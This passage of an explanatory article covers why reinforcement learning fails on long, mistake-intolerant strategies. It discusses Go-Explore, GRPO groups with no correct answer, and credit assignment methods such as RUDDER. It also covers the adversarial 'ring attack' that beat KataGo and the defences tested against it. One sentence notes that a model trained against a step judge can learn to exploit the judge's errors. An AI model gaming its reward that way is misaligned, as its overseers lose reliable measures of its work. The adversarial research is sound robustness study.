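This search produces a sequence of moves that may work only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way again. In a second phase, Go-Explore therefore uses the best sequences as demonstrations to train a policy in a version of the game with added randomness. The table gives these policies' average scores in two games.

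| Game | Go-Explore | Go-Explore with game knowledge | Previous best | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 102,571 | 0 | 6,463 |

The version with game knowledge defined its cells by facts such as the character's room and coordinates instead of by the shrunken screen. On Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged more than the human world record of 1.2 million. Without that knowledge, the method still beat the average human in all eleven difficult games that Ecoffet and colleagues focused on.

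Another test of Go-Explore used a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, trained for a billion frames without receiving a reward. So did an agent with a novelty bonus based on the same cells that Go-Explore used. Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

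These results are strong evidence that finding a working sequence was the main obstacle in these tasks, since learning went well once the search had found one. They depend on a simulator that can save and restore its state, although Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to earlier states by following a learned policy.

### Language models and groups without a success

The same problem now arises when developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one problem, each answer receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the method compares each reward with the rest of the group:

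advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The method makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of about 3.9, and each of the others gets about -0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the part of the gradient that depends on reward is then zero, whatever the model's parameters.

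Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 10,000 attempts. The probability that a group of 16 contains no success is

0.9999¹⁶ ≈ 0.998

so 99.8% of its groups teach it nothing, and it has to work through about 625 groups, or 10,000 answers, to find one that does.

Groups with no correct answer are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that in training with groups of 16, nearly 45% of groups had none early on, and about 35% still had none at the end. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), a higher share of problems without a correct answer was associated with a lower relative test score (a correlation of -0.86). This doesn't prove that the failed groups lowered the score, because a weaker model would also fail on more problems.

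Training can even make rare solutions harder to find. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a model trained with GRPO can settle too early on a narrow range of answers. It then stops producing unlikely attempts, including those it could have learned from.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies. One method, DAPO, detects groups whose rewards are all equal and replaces them with new samples. This saves training effort, but if the replacements come from easier problems, the hard one remains unsolved. Another method, RL-ZVP, calculates advantages for these groups from how uncertain the model was about each token (a word or piece of a word). This keeps the model learning, but the signal contains no information about what a correct answer looks like. Ruling out one action on the two-action lock identifies the right one, whereas a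 wrong proof rules out only one of an enormous number of possible proofs.

### Intermediate rewards, demonstrations and pretraining

One objection to this explanation is that designers rarely leave an agent to find a long sequence by chance. They can reward it for intermediate steps, show it how to do the task, or start with a pretrained model.

Rewards along the way would make the combination lock trivial. With a point for each right step, the agent would need only a few tries per step. But the designer has to know which steps are right, and a plausible guess can mislead. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. If its reward depends on its distance from the machine, it may walk into a dead end that happens to be close by, or knock over furniture to get there. Deep Sea already provides feedback on every move, and that feedback leads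 the agent away from the treasure. (Dividing a known reward among the steps that led to it doesn't help here, because the agent has to receive the reward first.)

If someone can already do the task, the agent can learn from demonstrations instead of searching for the winning sequence. Go-Explore also depends on demonstrations in its second phase, but it first has to find them by searching. When nobody knows the winning sequence, the designer can sometimes use a curriculum, a series of tasks or opponents of rising difficulty. Researchers used one to find an attack on a strong Go program. A curriculum works only if the agent can succeed at least occasionally at each stage.

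Pretraining is the strongest version of the objection, because it raises the chance of a correct action at every step. An agent that takes the right action half the time completes 20 steps about once in a million attempts. At 63% per step it succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, and at 90% about once in eight, so a group of 16 attempts usually includes a success. But longer tasks can cancel this gain. A model that gets 95.5% of its steps right completes a chain of 200 only about once in 10,000 attempts, if every step has to be right and errors are independent. The language models in *Don't Waste Mistakes* could already solve many of their problems when reinforcement learning began, yet more than a third of their groups still had no correct answer at the end. Pretraining makes many more tasks learnable, but the model still rarely finds a winning sequence for tasks at the edge of its ability.

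Researchers can check training records to see whether discovery is the obstacle in a particular case. If no attempt earned the reward, they can test the explanation by starting some episodes near the goal or adding one successful demonstration. If the agent has already succeeded thousands of times and still makes fatal mistakes, those mistakes have another cause.

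## Third explanation: the result cannot be traced to the move that caused it

An agent can reach the reward and still fail to learn how it got there. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the agent must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. Once the agent has completed the sequence by chance, exploration has succeeded, but the agent must still work out that picking up the key mattered and that most of its other moves didn't.

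Common algorithms are often bad at this. The survey cites studies in which DQN, PPO and A2C (another standard policy gradient method) struggled to learn from a few isolated successes. Results improved greatly when the agent replayed its successes more often. The replays added no new experience, so the algorithms must have been failing to use information they already had. Nobody yet knows what share of successes a given method needs to start converging on the best policy.

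### Minsky's problem

When Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem in 1961, he was thinking of games such as chess and checkers. A player makes a vast number of decisions on the way to a win, and the win doesn't show which of them deserve the credit. Minsky agreed with Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" carried enough information for a program to learn in a reasonable time.

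One answer is to share the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth of it. Minsky thought this could work only if the decisions were largely independent. His example of a failure was a learning program by Richard Friedberg, which generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and reinforced every instruction that appeared in a successful one. It solved a few very simple problems but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so rewarding each one separately taught the program very little.

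Pignatelli and colleagues give the problem a mathematical form. An assignment is a function K(c, a, g) that takes a context c (such as the current state), an action a and a goal g, and returns the influence of the action on the goal. The learner has to find parameters φ for an approximate function K̃ such that

K̃(c, a, g, φ) = K(c, a, g)

for every context, action and goal, using a limited amount of experience.

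This leaves open how to measure influence. Q-values are the usual choice, but they can be high for actions that have no influence at all. If the agent's first action has already secured a reward of 1, every later action has a Q-value of 1, whatever it is. The advantage corrects for this by subtracting the value of the state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The later actions then get an advantage of zero. A measure of causal influence would also exclude coincidences, but it is much harder to learn from experience.

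### Learning from whole episodes

The simplest way to estimate an action's value is to wait until the episode ends and record the return that followed. These Monte Carlo estimates are right on average, but each one reflects everything that happened after the action, so a single estimate can be far off.

Suppose an early action adds one point to the return, and each later step adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 such steps, the noise in the return has a standard deviation of 10. To measure the one-point difference with a standard error of half a point, the agent needs about 800 episodes with the action and 800 without it. With 400 later steps, it needs about 3,200 of each.

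In a game with only a final win or loss, the result is always 0 or 1, so its noise doesn't keep growing with the game's length. But every move in the game gets the same score. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with a robotics researcher who had rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo, gives an example. Two equally strong policies play 100 games of 300 moves, and one of them wins 51. Suppose they played as usual in 99 of the games, and in the other the winner happened to play one better move than it normally would. If the program then trains a policy to imitate the winner's moves, only that one move is useful, because the others train the policy to do what it already does. The ideal update would discard those other moves, but the program can't separate wins due to better play from wins due to luck.

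Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, works out how noisy such updates can be. A policy gradient method multiplies the result R by a sum with one term for each action:

R × (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_T)

Each S is the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely. The variance of the whole expression includes T terms for the separate actions and T(T − 1)/2 for pairs of actions, which comes to 44,850 pairs in a game of 300 moves. If the pairs are positively correlated, the variance can grow with the square of the length, so an episode ten times as long can have a hundred times the variance.

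Designers reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from the result, which turns it into an estimate of the advantage. A win from a position that the agent nearly always wins then counts for little. But the baseline has to be a good estimate of how well the agent usually does from each position, and the agent has to learn that estimate too.

### Learning from the next estimate

SARSA and Q-learning can update their estimates before the episode ends because they use the next estimate as part of the target. This is called bootstrapping. Only one step of chance enters each update, so the noise is much lower, but information travels backward slowly.

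Suppose an agent repeats the same successful route of 50 steps, with a reward only at the end and all its estimates starting at zero. The first episode changes only the estimate for the last step. The second also changes the estimate for the step before it. The estimate for the first step doesn't change until the 50th episode, and then only by a tiny amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, that estimate takes roughly 500 successful episodes to reach half of its correct value.

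Bootstrapping also introduces bias. If the estimate for the next state is five points too high, the target for the current state is too. Repeating the update won't average out the error, because the agent has to correct the later estimate first.

When the later estimates are accurate, however, bootstrapping can overcome the long delay between mistake and result that makes Go so difficult. A mistake may lose a group of stones a hundred moves later. If the program's value estimate falls as soon as the player makes the mistake, the update penalizes that move without waiting for the capture. If the network wrongly evaluates the group as safe, its estimate may not fall until just before the capture, and the update then penalizes a later move that didn't cause the loss.

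### Discounting, multi-step returns and traces

Discounting limits the noise from distant rewards by giving them less weight, but it weakens the signal by the same factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

of its value. An agent would then give up a win worth 1 point at step 500 for an immediate reward of 0.01. This isn't a slow learner's error, because for an agent that discounts at that rate, taking the small reward really is optimal. A factor of 0.999 keeps about 61% of the distant reward, but it also lets in more of the noise along the way.

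Multi-step returns are a compromise between waiting for the whole episode and using only the next estimate. The agent adds up n actual rewards and then uses its estimate for the state it has reached:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 1, this is the one-step target, and if n covers the rest of the episode, it is the Monte Carlo return. On the 50-step route, a ten-step method needs five episodes instead of 50 before the reward first affects the estimate at the start. It also depends less on its existing estimates. The largest error in the average target is at most γⁿ times the largest error in those estimates. At γ = 0.99, the largest error is guaranteed to shrink by only 1% with one step and by about 40% with 50 steps. However, the target contains the noise from all n steps.

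The agent doesn't have to choose a single n. It can average all the multi-step returns, giving each a weight λ times that of the one before. If λ is 0.9, the one-step return gets 10% of the weight, the two-step return 9%, the three-step return 8.1%, and so on. An eligibility trace achieves nearly the same effect without waiting for the later rewards. For each state, the agent keeps a number that goes up by 1 when it visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ on every step. It then computes how far the latest step differed from what it expected,

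δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and changes the estimate for every state in proportion to δ times that state's trace. A surprise at the end of the episode therefore changes the estimates for many earlier states at once.

Intermediate values of n and λ often work best. In a standard test, an agent estimates the values of 19 states in a row while moving left or right at random. After ten episodes, the average error was lower with intermediate values than with either one-step updates or full Monte Carlo returns.

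Traces assign credit by how recent an action was, which works poorly when the important action came early. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a state visited 50 steps ago gets about 0.3% of the credit given to the latest state, and one visited 100 steps ago gets about 0.001%. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that most methods rely on recency in some form, so they can reinforce actions near the goal that had nothing to do with reaching it.

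Their survey also distinguishes two reasons a result may come late. Sometimes an action helps only if the right actions follow it, as when an agent picks up a key and still has to open the door. In other cases the outcome is already settled but arrives later, so the learner has to ignore everything in between. A strategy that allows no mistakes has the first kind of delay in an extreme form, because an early action helps only if every later one is right.

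### Why tasks that allow no mistakes are worse

Suppose an agent takes the right action 90% of the time, has 50 steps left after the current one, and fails if it makes any mistake. If its current action is wrong, it can't succeed. If the action is right, its chance of success is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Getting the current action right therefore raises the chance of success from 0 to only about 0.5%, which is also why policy gradients vanish on the combination lock. The table shows how this increase changes as the agent gets better at the later steps.

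| Accuracy on each later step | Chance of success after a right action now | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 1.05 |

At 90% accuracy, an agent that takes the right action now still fails 99.5% of the time. An algorithm that gives the whole attempt one score will therefore penalize that action nearly every time. Over enough attempts, the rare successes outweigh these penalties, but until then the updates mostly reflect mistakes at other steps. If the agent could recover from mistakes, the action's effect on the score would become visible after far fewer attempts.

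If the task allows no mistakes, every action in a successful attempt must have been right. Failures can be ambiguous. If a mistake ends the episode at once, as in some versions of the cliff, the last action was the mistake. But if the episode continues to its normal end, an attempt with one wrong action out of 51 gets the same score as an attempt with 20.

Games against an opponent add another difficulty, because a mistake that should lose the game does so only if the opponent exploits it. Suppose a move is wrong, but the opponents in training punish it so rarely that it lowers the program's chance of winning only from 50% to 49.5%. Measuring that difference with a standard error half its size would take about 80,000 games with each choice. Against an opponent who always knew the right reply, a few games would be enough. Wins in Go can therefore contain serious mistakes, and a method that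 reinforces every move in a won game reinforces those mistakes too.

### RUDDER and hindsight credit assignment

Two methods from 2019 were designed to assign credit to an action based on its connection to the result rather than how long before the result it happened. One of them, RUDDER, by Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues, moves the reward to the point where the outcome became predictable.

RUDDER first trains a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it, to predict the final return of an episode. It then gives the agent a new reward at each step equal to the change in the prediction. Suppose an agent in the key-and-door task reaches the door after 50 steps and receives a reward of 1. The network predicts a return of 0.1 at the start, 0.8 after reading the step where the agent picks up the key, and 1 when the door opens. The agent therefore receives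 0.7 as soon as it picks up the key. The starting prediction of 0.1 is added to the first step's reward, so the new rewards still total 1. Because each episode keeps its original total, the best policy stays the same.

If the redistribution is perfect, the expected future reward after every step is zero, so the agent can learn an action's value by averaging the immediate reward for it. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER's advantage over eligibility traces and tree search grew exponentially with the delay. When they added RUDDER to PPO, Atari scores improved most in games with late rewards.

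RUDDER turns the credit assignment problem into a prediction problem, which neural networks are often good at. But the network still needs enough examples of success and failure to learn that the key matters. Its predictions can also reflect coincidences. If successful agents happened to pass a certain wall on the way to the key, the prediction might rise at the wall, and the agent would earn a reward for going there.

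Hindsight credit assignment, by Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues, starts from the result and asks how much more likely it makes each earlier action. In the form that Pignatelli and colleagues give, an action a that the agent took in state s before a return of z gets the credit

(1 − π(a|s) / P(a|s,z)) × z

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the action, and P(a|s,z) is the probability that it took the action given that the return was z. Suppose an agent next to the key picks it up 20% of the time. In successful episodes it must have picked it up, so P is 1, and with a return of 1 the credit is

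(1 − 0.2/1) × 1 = 0.8

Now suppose the agent turns left in an irrelevant corridor half the time, in successful and unsuccessful episodes alike. The two probabilities are equal, so the credit is zero, even if the turn came one step before the reward, because the formula doesn't use the number of steps between the action and the result.

The agent has to learn P from its own episodes, which is hard when few of them succeed. If its estimate of P is too small, the credit can also become very negative, because P is the denominator. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on small tasks designed to isolate particular difficulties, such as a long delay between a decisive choice and its effect. The method did well on these tasks, but they are much simpler than a full game, and a method that can learn P for a few states may not be able to learn it for Go.

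### Search as a source of training targets

Language models are now the most extreme case of many actions sharing one result. A model may write more than 100,000 tokens before a checker marks its answer right or wrong. As Jang explains, training usually computes one advantage for the whole answer and applies it to every token, so a useful insight and a pointless detour in the same answer get the same credit.

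In the interview, Jang suggested that treating each token as a separate action would make this worse by increasing the variance, but he withdrew that claim in the errata. If the only reward comes at the end, every token is followed by the same return R, so treating the tokens as separate actions produces exactly the same update as treating the whole response as one action. If each token had its own reward, treating them separately would reduce the variance. The update for the 900th token would then count only the rewards from that token onward and leave out the 899 earlier ones, which it couldn't have affected. Developers use one score for the whole response because they rarely have good scores for single tokens.

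AlphaGo learned its moves in a different way. On Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang describes the self-play procedure in these steps:

1. The policy network looks at the position and gives each move a probability.
2. A tree search, guided by the policy and by a second estimate of who is winning, examines perhaps 1,000 continuations.
3. The search visits the more promising moves more often, and the share of visits each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities.
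4. The program chooses its move from these new probabilities and repeats the process at the next position.
5. After the game, it trains the policy network to predict the search's probabilities directly.

Suppose the network gave a strong move a probability of 10% and the search gave it 60% of its visits. Training then raises the network's probability for that move, whether the program won or lost the game. A 300-move game supplies 300 targets, and none of them depends on identifying which move decided the result. The next search starts from a better network and can produce better targets.

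The idea is older than AlphaGo. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky discussed in 1961, compared its direct evaluation of a position with the evaluation it got by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference as a training signal. It could therefore learn from every move without finishing the game.

This avoids credit assignment for the policy but not for the value estimate. The program must still use the final results of its games to learn to judge who is winning. Jang says this is fairly easy near the end of a game, when little can change, and hardest in the middle. The search can carry accurate judgments of late positions back to earlier ones, but it can carry errors back too. He gives the example of a program that resigns most lost games early and so stops getting data on how they end. Its estimates for late positions get worse, and its search can start producing worse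 moves than the policy network would alone. One remedy is to make the program play about 10% of its games to the end.

A search can also mislead if it examines too few continuations, so its targets are usually better than the network's own choices but not always. The danger for a strategy that allows no mistakes is a position that the value estimate gets badly wrong. The search may then endorse the fatal move, and training will teach the network to play it with more confidence. (Whether search during play catches such mistakes is a separate matter.)

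When a program can't search, it needs another source of better moves. Jang describes an approach used in games such as StarCraft, where developers train a specialist against one fixed opponent and then train the main policy to imitate the specialist's actions. This again gives the main policy a target for every action. But the specialist learned from wins and losses by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it faced the original credit assignment problem.

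Tree search is hard to apply to language for two reasons. AlphaGo's method compares how often it has tried each move, but a language model has so many possible continuations that it will probably never try the same one twice. A half-finished argument is also much harder to judge than a Go position. Jang suspects that the search rule would favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem. He doesn't rule out that some form of search will eventually work.

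### Rewards for single steps

If search can't supply a target for every step, a judge might supply a reward instead. This can be an outcome reward, based only on the final result, or a process reward, based on the steps that led to it.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, compared two judges of solutions to mathematics problems. One was trained on whether solutions reached the right answer, and the other on about 800,000 human labels for single steps. For each problem, each judge picked the solution it rated highest out of 1,860. The judge trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the judge trained on final answers did so for 72.4%. Their training sets also differed in other ways, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap. The test also covered only choosing among finished solutions, which is easier than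 training a model that can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

Other methods get step-level credit without a separate judge. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) extends GRPO to agents that act over many turns. GRPO compares whole attempts at the same task. The new method also finds points where different attempts reached exactly the same situation, such as the same page of an online shop, and compares what followed each attempt's action there. If attempts that clicked one product usually ended in a completed purchase and attempts that clicked another didn't, the first click gets more credit. The method's success rate was more than 12 percentage points higher than GRPO's on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and more than 9 points higher on WebShop, a simulated online store.

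Both environments have a limited number of pages or rooms, so attempts often pass through the same situation. In a long proof or a free conversation, two attempts may never share a situation after the first sentence, in which case the method has nothing extra to compare. Jang describes the same obstacle for tree search.

Process rewards are limited mainly by the reliability of whatever produces them. Jang says that developers usually score sentences because nobody has a great way to score tokens, and that token rewards are often misspecified. Many qualities that developers care about, such as whether a program passes its tests, belong to the whole answer. Even a judge that is right about each step 95% of the time, with independent errors, will mislabel about five steps in a 100-step solution and will label every step correctly only 0.6% of the time. If a strategy allows no mistakes, one wrong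 step marked as right can ruin the result.

A developer can avoid the judge by testing each step. The model finishes the answer several times from that step onward, and the share of correct answers becomes the step's score. This takes a lot of compute, since 16 completions from each of 50 steps means 800 completions for a single answer. It also works worst where a strategy allows no mistakes. With 50 steps left and an accuracy of 90% on each, a right step leads to success about once in 194 completions. In 92% of cases, all 16 completions fail and the right step scores zero, the same as a wrong one.

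## Fourth explanation: self-play leaves kinds of position unvisited

Even perfect credit assignment can't teach a program about positions that never come up in its training. If neither copy of a program ever builds a certain shape in self-play, training can't correct a wrong judgment about that shape. On this explanation, a program's weaknesses are in the kinds of position that rarely come up in its training, and an opponent who can steer the game into one of them can beat it.

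The main evidence comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a program that learned by self-play and became far stronger than any human. They trained an agent, called an adversarial policy, solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. Amateurs could beat this agent, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

### How the ring attack works

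In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. When a player fills an enemy group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent can never fill both. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

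Most large groups branch like a tree. Occasionally a group loops around some enemy stones and connects to itself, forming a ring. If the enemy also surrounds it from outside, the ring may run out of liberties. Its owner can usually prevent this by capturing the stones inside or by linking the ring to a safe group.

The attack on KataGo goes like this:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost.
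2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

A Go expert on the team analysed one game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker began to prepare its bait, a square of four stones, on move 20, and started the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. After that, the ring could not be saved, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

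For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. KataGo's network evaluates the ring as safe, so the attacker's moves around it don't lower the estimate much. Tree search evaluates positions with the same network, so it repeats the mistake unless it looks far enough ahead to find the capture.

### Training against a frozen opponent

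Wang and colleagues call their method victim-play. The attacker trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. It trains only on positions where it is to move, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can run that network on any position but has no access to its parameters.

The attacker's network started with random parameters, so at first it lost nearly every game and, like an agent at the combination lock, had almost no successes to learn from. It could still learn from lost games because it was also trained to predict details such as which player would end up owning each point. Wang and colleagues also helped it with a curriculum, in which the first opponent was an early, weak version of KataGo that played without search. Each time the attacker won often enough (more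 than half its games at first, and later three quarters), it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more. By the end, KataGo was using 131,072 visits per move.

The first attacker trained in this way found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, and then passed too, which ended the game. The attacker won 99.9% of its games and was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. The attacker's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so neural networks can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network failed because the positions looked so different from those in its self-play games.

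The researchers patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass too early. The first attacker then lost all 1,000 test games, and they trained a new one against the patched program. This second attacker found the ring. Its training took the equivalent of about 2,220 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computation they estimated for KataGo's training. It played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. A version with roughly half that training won 94% of its games against the patched program. The final attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search lowered its win rate, but not to near zero.

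The attacker plays poorly against anyone but KataGo. A member of the team who was a Go novice beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on the online server KGS it earned only a novice's rank. So KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices beat the attacker. An idealized form of self-play provably approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical self-play can fail to do so in games with cycles like this one, such as rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in Go as players get stronger. By that argument, KataGo was strong enough that a novice-level player should have had no chance against it.

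### Other programs and a human attacker

The attacker also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never trained against. It still used KataGo's network to predict their replies, so its predictions were often wrong. The win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley, describes Pelrine as an amateur in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023). Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on KGS. Pelrine also beat that program after giving it nine extra stones at the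 start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

The weakness concerns a whole kind of shape. A human learned to exploit it as a general method and used it against several programs, which would hardly have been possible if the attack depended on an exact sequence of moves or a quirk of one network. But these programs all learned by similar methods and use similar networks, so the transfer results can't separate the effects of training from those of network design.

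### Why two copies seldom try it

For the attacker, building the ring is like walking along the cliff edge. The attacker gives up most of the board and gains nothing until it captures the ring. If the opponent understood the danger, it could capture the bait and win by a huge margin. Ordinary good play is a safer way to win, just as the upper rows of the grid are a safer way to the goal.

A copy of KataGo that tried the plan against another copy might well win, because the opponent would misjudge the danger. But the copy making the plan has the same network, so it also rates the ring as safe. It therefore evaluates every step toward the capture as a wasted move, and its search gives those steps few visits. As in Deep Sea, the immediate feedback points away from the reward. The plan is also unlikely to arise by chance. If it takes 30 unusual moves and KataGo would play each with a probability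 of 5%, the whole sequence would occur about once in 10³⁹ games.

The curriculum let the attacker find the plan in stages, each of which gave it enough wins to learn from. Early in training, it won through short traps that worked because KataGo's early versions often misjudged how many liberties a group had. Later it learned to leave KataGo with one very large group, only sometimes a ring, that was about to run out of liberties. About halfway through training, the attacker settled on rings, and toward the end it set traps in which the capture came several moves after the decisive mistake. Along the way, one of the oldest versions of KataGo became harder for the attacker to beat, apparently because it played so many unnecessary defensive moves that some happened to save its groups.

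So reinforcement learning did find a long plan that ordinary play would punish, once it had a fixed opponent and a curriculum. The fixed opponent mattered because it kept making the same mistake. An opponent that was also learning might have started punishing the plan before the attacker worked it out.

Pelrine's plan would have allowed no mistakes against a good defender, but it allowed several against this program. In the game with nine extra stones, the encirclement had many gaps, and the program could easily have made its group safe or captured important stones. KataGo also had room for error. In the game described above, it had dozens of turns on which a single move would have saved the ring. It lost because it misjudged the position. If it had judged the position correctly, it could have played quite imprecisely and still survived.

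Wang and colleagues compare a different Go position with cliff walking. They built it by hand so that Black can win by following a simple rule. Whenever White plays between two of Black's separate groups, Black must connect them at once, and otherwise Black may connect any pair. If Black always follows the rule, the groups all join up and capture a large white group, but one missed reply can lose the game. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40% of the time.

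They suspect that KataGo fails here because it has to follow the rule flawlessly for so long. If Black had to answer 20 threats and replied correctly to each 97.5% of the time, it would fail about 40% of the time, which is roughly the observed rate. But the board looks nothing like a normal game, so KataGo may make those errors because it lacked similar training positions.

### Three defences

If KataGo loses because it has seen too few rings, training it on more of them should help. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested two ways of doing this and also tried a different kind of network in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

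The first defence was already part of KataGo's official training. In December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's creator, began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-picked ring positions, including versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The extra training used 8% as much compute as the defence, and the attacker won with only a slight variation on its old strategy.

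Wu added positions from newer attacks in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that built a larger, more oblong ring and won 75% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The second defence started from the undefended KataGo and alternated between training it against the current attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play. With a modest amount of search, each new version of KataGo won most of its games against each earlier attacker, but rarely all of them. The final attacker still beat the final KataGo 59% of the time at 4,096 visits, with a ring around an unusually small group.

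Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of its games when the defended program used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At equal search, the undefended program they started from won 66% of its games against the defended one.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, the standard kind for images and boards, with a vision transformer. This program learned entirely from its own games and won two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against this program without further training, and 78% after further training.

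The table compares the main attacks.

| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
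| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small interior | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row gives 10% where Wang and colleagues gave 14%, because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The figure for the transformer is so large because the transformer had little training and the figure includes the compute used to train the original attacker. The extra training alone took less compute than training the transformer did.

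Attackers did need more training per win against these defences, and their win rates were lower than the original 97%. Finding a new attack also took more compute than training against a known one. In the arms race, the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help to build one. So far, each defence has worked mainly against the attacks the program trained on.

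### The dispute over the cause

Wu's first explanation was that a convolutional network may overcount the liberties of a ring-shaped group. Each layer passes information only between nearby points on the board, so information about one end of a long group has to travel along it step by step. Suppose part of the network keeps a running count of liberties. If three liberties lie to the east of a stone and the stone has one of its own, the network passes the number four on to the west. The count comes out right in a group shaped like a line or a tree because it stops at the ends, but in a ring it can go round again. The network may then treat a doomed ring with six liberties as if it had 12 or 18, and so rate it as very safe.

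Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring shape itself affects KataGo's evaluations. They took positions containing a ring and broke it by changing the colour of one or two stones, without changing the best move or any group's true safety. Many versions of KataGo gave the original and altered positions very different evaluations. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in a few parts of one late layer, and training on ring positions changed those parts. This fits Wu's account, but it doesn't show that the network is counting liberties twice.

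A transformer can relate distant points in a single layer, so it doesn't need to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer still lost to ring attacks. They conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause. Their transformer had only 16 layers, however, and they don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better. They also mention another group's hybrid of the two designs, which was still vulnerable but more robust on a set of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size. Changing the design may therefore reduce the weakness, even if it doesn't remove it.

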